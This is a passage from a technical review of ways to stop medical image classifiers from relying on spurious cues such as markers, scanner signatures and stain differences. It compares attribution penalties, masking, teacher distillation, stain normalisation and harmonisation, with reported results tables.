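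Two experiments on handwritten digits suggest that the penalties work better on localised cues. When a grey patch in a corner indicated the digit, test accuracy was 60.1% with standard training, 99.0% with RRR and 97.2% with contextual decomposition. When the digit's colour was the cue, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which contain colour but no shape. With the colours inverted at test time, this penalty raised accuracy from 0.2% to only 31.0%, and RRR did not improve it.

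### ISNet: penalising relevance outside the lungs

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, penalise LRP heatmaps. They call the result an implicit segmentation network (ISNet), because the classifier has to learn for itself where the lungs end. For each training image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every class and take absolute values.
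2. Divide each heatmap by its average relevance inside the lungs.
3. Set the relevance inside the lungs to zero.
4. Pool the remaining relevance into one number $r$, giving the most weight to the highest values so that a small marker cannot hide in a large, quiet background.
5. Add a penalty, which with the usual setting simplifies to $\ln(1+r)$.

Dividing by the relevance inside the lungs prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking the whole heatmap. A further term keeps the total relevance inside the lungs within a normal range. Every class needs its own heatmap because a marker can make COVID-19 the highest-scoring class by lowering the other classes' scores, and the COVID-19 heatmap would not show this effect.

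In the main experiment, ISNet classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The training set drew different classes from different sources. The main competing method was a pipeline that masks everything outside the lungs before classifying. A pretrained segmentation network also supplied the masks for training ISNet.

Bassi and colleagues first added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image to indicate its class. They tested the classifier on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with the shapes switched between classes. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

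| Method | Same shapes | No shapes | Switched shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Lung segmentation, then classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The shapes had essentially no effect on either ISNet or the pipeline. The next table shows results without planted shapes, on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. It includes a second task, tuberculosis, for which the diseased and healthy training images again came from different archives.

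| Method | COVID-19 task, macro-F1 | COVID-19 task, AUROC | Tuberculosis, macro-F1 | Tuberculosis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Lung segmentation, then classification | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

On tuberculosis images like those in the training data, however, standard training scored higher than ISNet, with a macro-F1 above 0.985 compared with 0.974. This would be expected if ISNet no longer relied on a shortcut.

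### Why did the lung pipeline do worse?

Cues outside the lungs cannot explain the pipeline's lower scores, because its classifier never received them. Bassi and colleagues repeated the planted-shape experiment on photographs of dogs and of faces. Without the shapes, ISNet scored only 0.03 higher than the pipeline on dogs and 0.01 higher on faces, both within the margins of error. The large gap seems specific to the X-rays.

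They suggest that the pipeline may base decisions on the outline of the mask, which ISNet never receives as input. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training a classifier on the masks alone.

Most of the gap came from pneumonia cases. Of 1,295 X-rays with pneumonia not caused by COVID-19, the pipeline labelled 420 as COVID-19 and ISNet only four. ISNet's separation is surprisingly clean for two diseases that look alike on an X-ray. If the external test set also took each class from a different source, contrast or texture inside the lungs could have helped ISNet, because its penalty does not address cues there.

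The pipeline also depends on its segmentation network in clinical use. Without that network, the classifier received whole X-rays and its macro-F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

ISNet's main drawback is training time, which grows with the number of classes. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) presents three versions that need only one or two heatmaps per image. One adds a second heatmap that contains only positive relevance, because when the classes' heatmaps are summed, positive relevance for one class could cancel negative relevance for another. Another explains the probability of the least likely class, which depends on all the scores, and the third picks a class at random, choosing the winning class half of the time. Their macro-F1 scores on the COVID-19 task were 0.715, 0.770 and 0.731, all above the pipeline's. With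 three classes they train no faster than the original, but with 120 they take about a day instead of an estimated two months.

### When low attribution hides a cue

A penalty can lower the attribution score without lowering the cue's influence. For example, if a unit outputs 1 whenever a marker is bright enough, making a bright marker slightly brighter doesn't change the output. The input gradient at the marker is therefore zero, but erasing the marker could reverse the diagnosis.

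Training can exploit gaps like this. One method in the ISNet comparison penalised Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap computed from a late layer. According to Bassi and colleagues, the network learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that hid its use of the background on the COVID-19 task. Its macro-F1 was 0.466, lower than with standard training. They argue that LRP is immune to this because it follows relevance through every layer. The planted-shape results support their argument for cues outside the mask, since switching the shapes tests the network without relying on a heatmap.

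*Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023) reports a similar problem with RRR on knee X-rays. The largest quarter of the input gradients covered 33% of the spurious signal with standard training and still covered 29% with RRR. In the last of four layers examined, the strongest activations covered all of the signal in both cases. Penalising the activations reduced coverage to zero for both the gradients and the last layer's activations, but activations in the third layer examined still covered 99%. That 99% may be harmless, because activations show what a network encodes rather than what it uses.

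### The right region, the wrong feature

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks that focus on the relevant part of an image also generalise better. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two archives, with 90% of the diseased patients coming from one archive in training and from the other in testing. They made the same switch with the direction of the X-ray beam in a second task, recognising pneumonia.

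Two of their methods, RRR and GradMask, penalise input gradients outside the mask. A third, ActDiff, penalises the distance between the network's representations of the full image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. As a control, they trained on the shuffled copies alone. The mask was a circle excluding the image edges for the heart task and boxes around the disease for pneumonia. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the most highly attributed pixels, divided by the area they cover together.

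| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUROC the most, but its overlap with the diseased area fell. GradMask raised the overlap but diagnosed no better than chance. The researchers found no reliable relation between AUROC and overlap on either task, though they found one on simple synthetic images with a cue in a fixed corner. The samples were small and the shifts extreme, so the relation may be stronger in other settings.

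One explanation is that the beam direction changes the appearance of the whole chest, including inside the boxes. A mask cannot separate two features in the same place. Similarly, a classifier confined to the optic disc could still use the disc's size.

The remedies reduced performance when the training data contained no such correlation. ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 for the heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

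In the control, networks trained on shuffled copies worked on whole heart X-rays, while the COVID-19 pipeline's performance collapsed without its segmentation network. Shuffling preserves overall brightness and adds no consistent border, which may make whole images less unfamiliar to the network. But the circular mask also removed much less of the picture than the COVID-19 segmentation did, which could explain the difference too.

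### Penalising a direction instead of a region

A chest drain lies over the lung, so penalising the classifier for using regions outside the lungs doesn't stop it from using the drain. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, instead penalise reliance on the drain within the classifier's representation. They subtract the average representation of X-rays without a drain from the average with one to get a direction $v$. If a linear head scores a representation $z$ as $w\cdot z$, one version of the penalty is $(w\cdot v)^2$, which is zero when moving the representation along $v$ leaves the score unchanged.

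The training set was 1,152 CheXpert images in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. Accuracy in the worst-performing of the four combinations of drain and disease was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with balanced training data. The penalty closed most of this gap. Some versions of the penalty matched or beat balanced training when a language model identified the spurious features and the penalty covered several directions.

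The researchers gave the language model no drain labels, but they balanced its 600 images by drain and disease and used drain labels to choose the settings. The test set had 25 patients in each combination of drain and disease, so one patient changes the accuracy for that combination by four percentage points. Even 56% accuracy is poor for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### A teacher trained on clean images

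In 2025, Boland and colleagues selected a small set of images without the cue, trained a "teacher" network on them and froze it. A "student" network then learned from the large, biased dataset while imitating the teacher. This method needs no masks or cue labels for the large dataset.

The student has to match the teacher in the intermediate layers as well as in its final answers. Probes at several depths in both networks predict the disease, and the student minimises

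$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}}+\sum_i\alpha_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i^{\text{student}}\,\|\,q_i^{\text{teacher}}\big).$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two networks' predicted probabilities at depth $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a weight, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the predictions agree. After each pass through the data, the procedure freezes the student's encoder and refits its probes.

The main experiments used 2,914 CheXpert images for pneumothorax and 1,120 ISIC images for malignant lesions, with noise or squares added as cues. The teacher received 20% of the images in clean form, and the student received the rest. The table shows how much more often the classifiers detected the disease in aligned images than in misaligned ones, at a correlation of 95%. CutMix replaces parts of an image with patches from other training images.

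| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Clean teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Standard, no cue in training | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The teacher method also worked when the cue predicted the label perfectly. On X-rays from another hospital, the students' AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the cue, compared with 0.46 to 0.69 for standard training and 0.74 for a network trained without any cue. The method can handle a missing combination of cue and disease because the clean set needs only diseased and healthy images without the cue, and both are available when the cue is a colour chart.

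The comparison favours the teacher method because the other methods used their published settings, without tuning for these data, and had no clean subset to learn from. The comparison tables also omit the teacher's own performance, so it is unclear how much the student gained from the biased images.

Imitating the teacher's intermediate layers was essential. For the fixed square on X-rays, at a perfect correlation, the gap was 0.08 when the student imitated five intermediate layers and 0.66 when it imitated only the final answer. A teacher pretrained on everyday photographs, with no training on the disease, left a gap of 0.24. The teacher can be a smaller network than the student, which reduces the risk of the teacher memorising a small clean set.

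A teacher trained on only 5% of the skin images (56 photographs) still reduced the bias substantially, though more images worked better. Teachers trained on another hospital's X-rays also helped but needed more data. When the cue is simple, the teacher's images must be almost free of it. The student was noticeably worse when noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images and none of its healthy ones. A randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%.

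Nearly all of these cues were artificial. In the synthetic brain scans, where the cue was a subtle deformation and the tuning data were also biased, the teacher significantly reduced the gap, but it remained larger than after training without the cue.

### What each route needs

| | Masking | Attribution penalty | Clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks or labels for training | Organ mask for every image | Organ or artefact mask for every image | Small set of images without the cue |
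| Extra computation in training | One segmentation per image | One segmentation per image, attributions at every step | Training the teacher, refitting the probes |
| Extra computation in the clinic | One segmentation per image | None | None |

All three still need diagnoses for the training images, and unbiased data for tuning if possible. The penalty and masking can use the same automatic masks, so neither saves labelling for a developer who already has them. The penalty does save computation after training. Bassi and colleagues found that ISNet ran 70% to 108% faster than the pipeline and had almost 80% fewer parameters. A segmentation error in the clinic can also spoil the pipeline's diagnosis, whereas ISNet needs masks only during training.

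In exchange, masking also removes unfamiliar objects outside the lungs, which could still change the answer of a classifier trained with a penalty.

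## Scanner, stain and hospital signatures spread over the whole image

Masking, inpainting and most attribution penalties require outlining the region that contains the cue. This is impossible for many of the cues that identify a hospital, because the hospital's equipment alters every pixel of the image in much the same way.

### How equipment marks every pixel

A simple model of an X-ray from scanner $s$ is

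$$x_s=T_s(k_s*u)+\eta_s,$$

where $u$ is an ideal image of the patient, $k_s$ blurs it, $T_s$ converts the signal into grey levels and $\eta_s$ is noise. The detector accounts for much of the blur. The tube voltage and the manufacturer's processing software largely determine the contrast, and a lower exposure gives a noisier image.

A network can detect this signature in almost any patch. If the noise in a flat region is independent from pixel to pixel, an estimate of its level from $N$ pixels has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$. For a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, the error is about 3%, which is small enough to distinguish two scanners whose noise levels differ by 10%. It is therefore not surprising that Zech and colleagues could identify an X-ray's hospital from most small patches of the image.

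On microscope slides, the signature is mainly colour. Laboratories usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns the rest pink. The shades depend on the dye recipe, the time in the dye and the thickness of the slice, and the scanner then changes the colour and sharpness. The scanner alone can have a large effect. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) reports an average F1 score of 0.683 for finding dividing cells when the training and test slides came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when they came from different ones.

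*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing scanners lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings. The losses were largest in MRI, moderate in X-rays and very small in CT. CT values are calibrated to a physical scale, while the brightness of an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit.

### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 radiographs

A developer can check for a cue spread over the whole image before training a diagnostic classifier. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the contrast of one. They trained a network, or "detective", to tell the halves apart. No image showed disease, so the network could learn only the change in contrast. They trained a second detective on sharpness in the same way.

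The researchers tested each detective in two ways on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and months. It had to score near chance on the unaltered images, since an AUROC well above 0.5 would suggest that it was responding to the disease. It also had to separate the classes almost perfectly after the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class. Both detectives passed, and the researchers ran them on four other COVID-19 collections. The table gives the AUROCs for separating positive from negative images.

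| Collection | Contrast detective | Sharpness detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Computer scientists assembled the public COVIDx collection, while medical professionals curated the other three collections. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three. A classifier trained on a similar number of Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

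The detectives show that contrast and sharpness could predict the label in COVIDx, but they don't show how much the classifier relied on these cues. The classifier may also have used markers or other signs of the source. Each detective can detect only the kind of alteration it was trained on, so a score near 0.5 does not rule out a different diffuse cue.

The contrast detective also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.05, which is equivalent to 0.95 if the labels are swapped. A developer who adds synthetic X-rays to only one class could therefore introduce a contrast cue, even if the images look realistic.

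### Hospital and race from ordinary X-rays

Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a standard network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study with several clinical centres. The network identified the centre with over 95% accuracy. Patient demographics and outcomes also differed considerably between centres, so a network could predict an outcome partly by recognising where the X-ray was taken.

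*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts that Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans, and that it did so with moderate accuracy. The same route might explain this result, since a knee does not show what someone eats but the centre and the patient's background may be related to diet.

The grey levels of a chest X-ray contain some information about the patient's race, even without any anatomy. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each grey level, which discards every shape and position. A simple neural network trained on these percentages to distinguish Black from white patients had an AUROC of 0.692.

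The paper's best reported result is an AUROC of 0.772, for decision trees that distinguished Black patients from everyone else, but this figure may have been swapped with the trees' accuracy, reported as 68.5%. On the same task, the neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUROC of 0.684. If the trees' figures were swapped, their AUROC was 0.685, which is still well above chance.

Some of the signal could come from the hospitals, which differ in equipment and patients. To reduce the effect of these differences, Burns and colleagues also analysed X-rays from a single scanner model, separately for underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients. Decision trees still distinguished Black from white patients with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.67. Scanner model and broad differences in body size therefore don't fully explain the signal, though finer differences in build or exposure might.

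A network given whole images scored 0.99, so the grey-level counts contain only part of the information about race. This may help explain why CLAHE made almost no difference to race prediction in Sutariya and Petersen's experiment.

### Normalise the stain, vary it or train against it

Stain normalisation is the usual preprocessing remedy for slides. It relies on a physical law of how dyes absorb light. If the background brightness is $I_0$, the brightness of colour channel $c$ is

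$$I_c=I_0\,e^{-(A_{c1}C_1+A_{c2}C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the amounts of the two dyes at that pixel and $A$ describes how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. A widely used method by Macenko and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take the negative logarithm of $I_c/I_0$ at every pixel, so that the contributions of the two dyes add up.
2. Find the plane that best fits these values, and take the directions near its two extremes as the colours of the dyes.
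3. Calculate how much of each dye is present at each pixel.
4. Rebuild the image with the same amounts of dye but the dye colours of a reference slide.

Random stain variation adds colour differences to the training images instead of removing them. Each time an image comes up in training, software changes the amounts of dye slightly and at random, for example by replacing $C_i$ with $g_iC_i+h_i$. The developer fixes the range of variation in advance, so this is also non-adaptive preprocessing, but the network still has to learn that shades of stain are unreliable. In the clinic, the network takes unedited slides, whereas normalisation has to process every slide. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, measured normalisation times of 22 to 218 minutes for a large slide.

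They compared the two remedies on four tasks, including finding metastases in lymph nodes and dividing cells in breast tissue. All the training slides came from one Dutch medical centre. Eight of the nine test sets came from other centres, and the ninth came from the Dutch centre but used a different stain and scanner. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the nine test sets. Both columns show results for classifiers trained with random rotations and random changes in shape, brightness and contrast.

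| Normalisation | No random stain variation | Mild random stain variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Greyscale | 0.939 | not tested |
| Macenko | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Matching colours by cell structure | 0.911 | 0.933 |
| Neural network | 0.933 | 0.946 |

The neural network in the last row had learned to restore slides whose colours had been randomly changed. Normalisation helped a great deal when the developer did not vary the stain, but added nothing on average when they did. Tellez and colleagues suggest that the older normalisation methods may hide useful features.

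*Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Otálora, Atzori and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial training to the comparison, using a second head and gradient reversal to remove information about where a slide came from. The table gives AUROCs for recognising dividing breast cells and grading prostate cancer on slides from outside centres.

| Training | Dividing cells | Prostate grade |
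|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.801 | 0.637 |
| Random colour variation | 0.827 | 0.674 |
| Macenko normalisation | 0.848 | 0.663 |
| Adversarial | 0.915 | 0.684 |
| Colour variation and normalisation | 0.793 | 0.680 |
| Colour variation and adversarial | 0.845 | 0.691 |
| All three | 0.826 | 0.671 |

Adversarial training was clearly best for dividing cells, but on the prostate slides most of the remedies were within about 0.02 of each other. Adversarial training also lowered the AUROC for dividing cells from 0.960 to 0.897 on slides from the training laboratory. Normalisation improved the ranking of cells from other laboratories but lowered the F1 score from 0.71 to 0.54, so the cut-off no longer suited the normalised images. The researchers chose learning rates by test-set results, which may have inflated all the scores somewhat.

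*Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images* (Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues, 2019) reports a different ranking on the same collection of dividing cells. At new laboratories, adversarial training worked best when combined with colour variation (F1 score 0.609). The second task was outlining nuclei, using training slides that already came from many hospitals. Normalisation alone was best on familiar tissue types (0.821), and normalisation with adversarial training was best on new ones (0.851). Adding adversarial training to colour variation made the results worse in this task.

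Lafarge and colleagues suggest that normalisation works well when the training slides cover a wide range of stains, while colour variation and adversarial training help more when the range is narrow. On prostate slides, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Classification of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images* also found adversarial training more robust than colour normalisation.

The size of the second head's input matters for diffuse cues. Lafarge and colleagues treated every training slide as a separate source and trained the second head to identify the slide from patches of 24 by 24 pixels, while the head that recognised dividing cells received patches of 64 by 64. A small patch is enough to show the stain but not the whole structure of a cell. They warn that if the second head receives too large a patch, it may use features of the slide that are relevant to the diagnosis, and the encoder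 would then learn to discard them.

### Does normalisation remove the hospital?

These comparisons mostly test how well a network performs on an unfamiliar stain, rather than whether it relies on a shortcut. Tellez and colleagues trained on slides from one centre, so differences between hospitals could not have predicted the label in training. The experiments on dividing cells also used training data from a single laboratory.

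In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) tested whether normalisation removes the hospital's signature. They trained networks to identify the hospital separately within each of six cancer types, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with contributions from many hospitals. The AUROCs ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. After normalisation they fell modestly, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer type. Converting the slides to greyscale had the largest effect, but the networks could still identify the hospital.

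Normalisation corrected some differences in average colour but had little effect on differences in texture, which is how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Blur and image compression change texture, and adjusting the dye colours cannot reverse those changes.

Howard and colleagues also added a stain artefact to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network identified those slides with an AUROC of 1.00. The most effective normalisation method lowered this only to 0.934, so the network could still detect the artefact even though it consisted entirely of stain.

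### Harmonising brain MRI, or unlearning the scanner

MRI researchers call the corresponding preprocessing harmonisation. One common method, ComBat, adjusts measurements taken from the scans, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. For patient $j$ at hospital $s$, it assumes that a measurement is

$$z_{sj}=\alpha+\beta y_{sj}+\gamma_s+\delta_s\varepsilon_{sj},$$

where $y_{sj}$ is the diagnosis, $\gamma_s$ is the hospital's shift, $\delta_s$ is its scale and $\varepsilon_{sj}$ is the remaining variation. ComBat estimates the shift and scale for each hospital and removes them. It combines information across many measurements, which makes the estimates more stable for hospitals with few patients.

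Other methods produce a new scan. *ImUnity* (2021) compresses each scan into a representation and uses a generator to rebuild it with a different scanner's appearance. A second head tries to identify the scanner from the representation, and the encoder minimises a confusion loss, as in Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's work on rulers and ink. With $S$ scanners and $p_s$ for the probability that the head gives to scanner $s$, this loss is

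$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s.$$

The generator has no direct connections from the early layers of the encoder, because these would let the scanner's signature bypass the representation.

Adversarial unlearning uses the same losses inside the diagnostic network. Dinsdale and colleagues used it to remove scanner information while the network learned its main task, and the ImUnity paper credits them with bringing the idea to medical imaging. The network outputs only a prediction, not a harmonised scan. *FedHarmony* (2022) applies unlearning to data distributed across sites.

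Harmonised scans can be used for any later task, and a radiologist can inspect them for missing lesions. But a harmoniser trained without diagnoses may remove small lesions unless the developer adds a loss to preserve them. In unlearning, the diagnostic loss encourages the encoder to keep evidence of lesions, but only for the disease it is being trained to diagnose.

The results on slides may not carry over to MRI, because stain normalisation can rely on a physical model of two dyes, while a change of MRI settings can alter the contrast between tissues in ways that no single colour or brightness correction can reverse. A fair test would be to train one classifier on harmonised scans and another with unlearning, then compare them on images from a scanner not used for either method.

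### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Pathology foundation models have seen slides from far more patients than the networks in these experiments, but they still encode the hospital. To measure this, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, created a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 34 medical centres. Its robustness index examines the images whose representations are closest to each other. With $SO$ for the number of neighbouring pairs with the same tissue class but different centres, and $OS$ for pairs with different classes but the same centre,

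$$\text{robustness index}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

An index near 1 means images group by biology, and one near 0 means they group by hospital. The published version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found shortcomings in all 20 models it tested. According to a figure caption in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, for every model, a linear probe could recover the medical centre of most patches.

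Results from TCGA need more careful interpretation because each source code in the archive belongs to one hospital and one cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out. Recognising the cancer therefore narrows down the source. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that a slide's source could be predicted with 70% accuracy from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and with 86% accuracy from one trained to recognise cancer types, but some of the 86% may come from recognising the cancer rather than a hospital signature. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by testing within each cancer type.

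The contrastive fine-tuning paper also presents a remedy, SPECTRA, which uses a public set of tissue samples stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. Training moves the representation of each small tissue tile closer to that of the matching tile under another stain or scanner, and further from those of 899 other tiles with the same stain and scanner as the match. Because all the candidates share one stain and scanner, the signature cannot help the model find the match. Training updates less than 5% of the model's weights and needs no diagnoses.

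Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report similar gains from a method whose details they have not published. The table gives the average robustness index before and after each kind of fine-tuning for the five models both groups tested.

| Model | SPECTRA, before | SPECTRA, after | Filiot and colleagues, before | Filiot and colleagues, after |
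|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.858 | 0.918 |

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 grouped lymph node images from five Dutch centres by scanner. Three centres with the same scanner formed one cluster, and the other two each formed their own. After fine-tuning, it mixed the centres and grouped the images by whether they contained tumour, although the fine-tuning had used no images from these centres.

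Performance on other tasks also mostly improved, so the models did not become robust by discarding much useful information. The SPECTRA scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The index also measures only the nearest neighbours, so even when its value is high, a probe might still identify the hospital, and a head trained on biased data might still use that information.

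Other results suggest that the problem is less severe for some tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness, particularly after adding a few slides with varied stains to the training data. Normalising slides before they enter a foundation model carries a risk. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation measurably shifted the representations even of models already robust to stain, so it may be changing more than colour.

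*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) argues that foundation models fail on new brain MRI datasets because they encode the same kind of content differently in each dataset. Shifting and rescaling each feature might not be enough to fix this.

### When the patients differ as well as the scanners

Hospitals also differ in how many of their patients have a disease, and harmonisation can treat this difference as a scanner effect. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and 100 patients each. The disease affects 75 patients at hospital A and 25 at hospital B. A feature averages 1 in diseased patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

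The feature's average is 0.75 at A and 0.25 at B. A method that ignores the diagnosis would treat this difference as a scanner effect and subtract each hospital's average. Diseased patients would then average 0.25 at A and 0.75 at B, and healthy patients would average −0.75 at A and −0.25 at B. The average gap between a diseased patient at A and a healthy one at B, the most common pairing, would shrink from 1 to 0.5. The AUROC over all 200 patients would fall to 0.83, although there was no scanner effect to remove. If every patient at A had the disease and none at B did, subtracting the averages would remove all of the feature's diagnostic value.

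ComBat can avoid this by including the diagnosis (the term $\beta y_{sj}$ in its formula) when it estimates the hospital's shift. This works only if at least one hospital has both diseased and healthy patients, because otherwise no one can tell from the data how much of the difference comes from the scanner and how much from the disease.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested ComBat with classifiers trained on representations from six pathology foundation models, using slides from two hospitals at a time. They set the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides at five levels, from none to the maximum, and always tested on slides where the two were unrelated. Their score averages balanced accuracy over the five levels, giving the three middle ones double weight.

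Most classifiers got much worse as the correlation between hospital and disease rose, so they were relying on hospital signatures. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset and raised it in the other 14, for an average drop of 0.63 percentage points. It often raised the score on lymph node slides, by up to 7.8 points, but nearly always lowered it on breast cancer slides from TCGA, by up to 8.5. Confounding between disease and hospital could explain the losses, but not why the results differed so much between datasets. The breast cancer set had only 39 slides of the rarer type, which may have made ComBat's estimates unreliable.

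Adversarial training against the hospital has the same weakness when prevalence differs, because it aims for marginal invariance, meaning the same overall distribution of features at every hospital. SPECTRA avoids this by comparing the same or adjacent slices of tissue, so the mix of disease is identical under every stain and scanner. A hospital that replaces a slide scanner could make the same kind of comparison by rescanning some old slides.

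Patient populations often do differ between hospitals. In TCGA, Howard and colleagues found that tumour stage varied between hospitals in all six cancer types. But a network that used only patients' clinical characteristics identified the hospital with an average AUROC of just 0.623, so most of the signature in the images was probably technical.

Researchers estimated how much classifiers benefited from hospital signatures by dividing the slides into training and test sets in two ways. The first division allowed slides from the same hospital in both sets. The second kept each hospital's slides in one set and balanced the outcomes as evenly as possible. Networks could predict 56 features, including mutations and survival, with the first division. With the second, AUROC was lower for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer significantly predictable.

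## How much diagnostic information survives

When Howard and colleagues' networks could no longer raise their scores by recognising the hospital, their AUROC fell for 51 of the 56 features. The obvious explanation is that the earlier scores were too high, but a remedy can also lower scores by making the classifier worse at diagnosis.

### Three reasons why accuracy falls

If a classifier scores lower after a spurious cue is removed, the earlier score may have been inflated because the test images had the same spurious correlation as the training images. Alternatively, removing the cue may have removed real signs of disease, as when a tight lung mask blacks out the lung behind the heart. Or the signs may still be present in the image, and even in the model's representation, but the classifier may give them too little weight.

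The example of 1,000 images shows how to tell lost inflation from a loss of real performance. The classifier that combined the sign and the cue had an AUROC of 0.98 on familiar images. If the repaired classifier scores 0.85 on both familiar and balanced images, it uses the sign as well as possible, and the whole drop was lost inflation. If it scores only 0.75 on balanced images, some real performance is missing, and the developer can look for the cause by freezing the encoder and refitting the head on balanced data. If the AUROC then returns to 0.85, the sign was in the representation and the old head underused it. If it stays at 0.75, the encoder has probably lost the sign or never learned it.

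In practice, nobody knows the target, which was 0.85 in the worked example. The best substitute is the performance of a network trained on images without the cue, which Boland and colleagues used as their reference. Researchers can also check an edit more simply by applying it to images that never contained the cue and seeing whether diagnosis suffers. This works for inpainting but not for lung masks, since every X-ray has something outside the lungs, which is why the small losses after masking were so hard to interpret.

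### Why a fixed edit cannot add information

An edit fixed before training computes a new image $g(x)$ from the old one without using the patient's diagnosis $Y$. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then guarantees that

$$I(g(x);Y)\le I(x;Y).$$

An edited image contains no more information about the diagnosis than the original did, however elaborate the edit. This applies to CLAHE, to a segmentation network, and to a generator that paints in missing skin, even one trained on millions of other images. The outline of a mask can make the diagnosis easier to learn, but any diagnostic information it contains was already in the X-ray.

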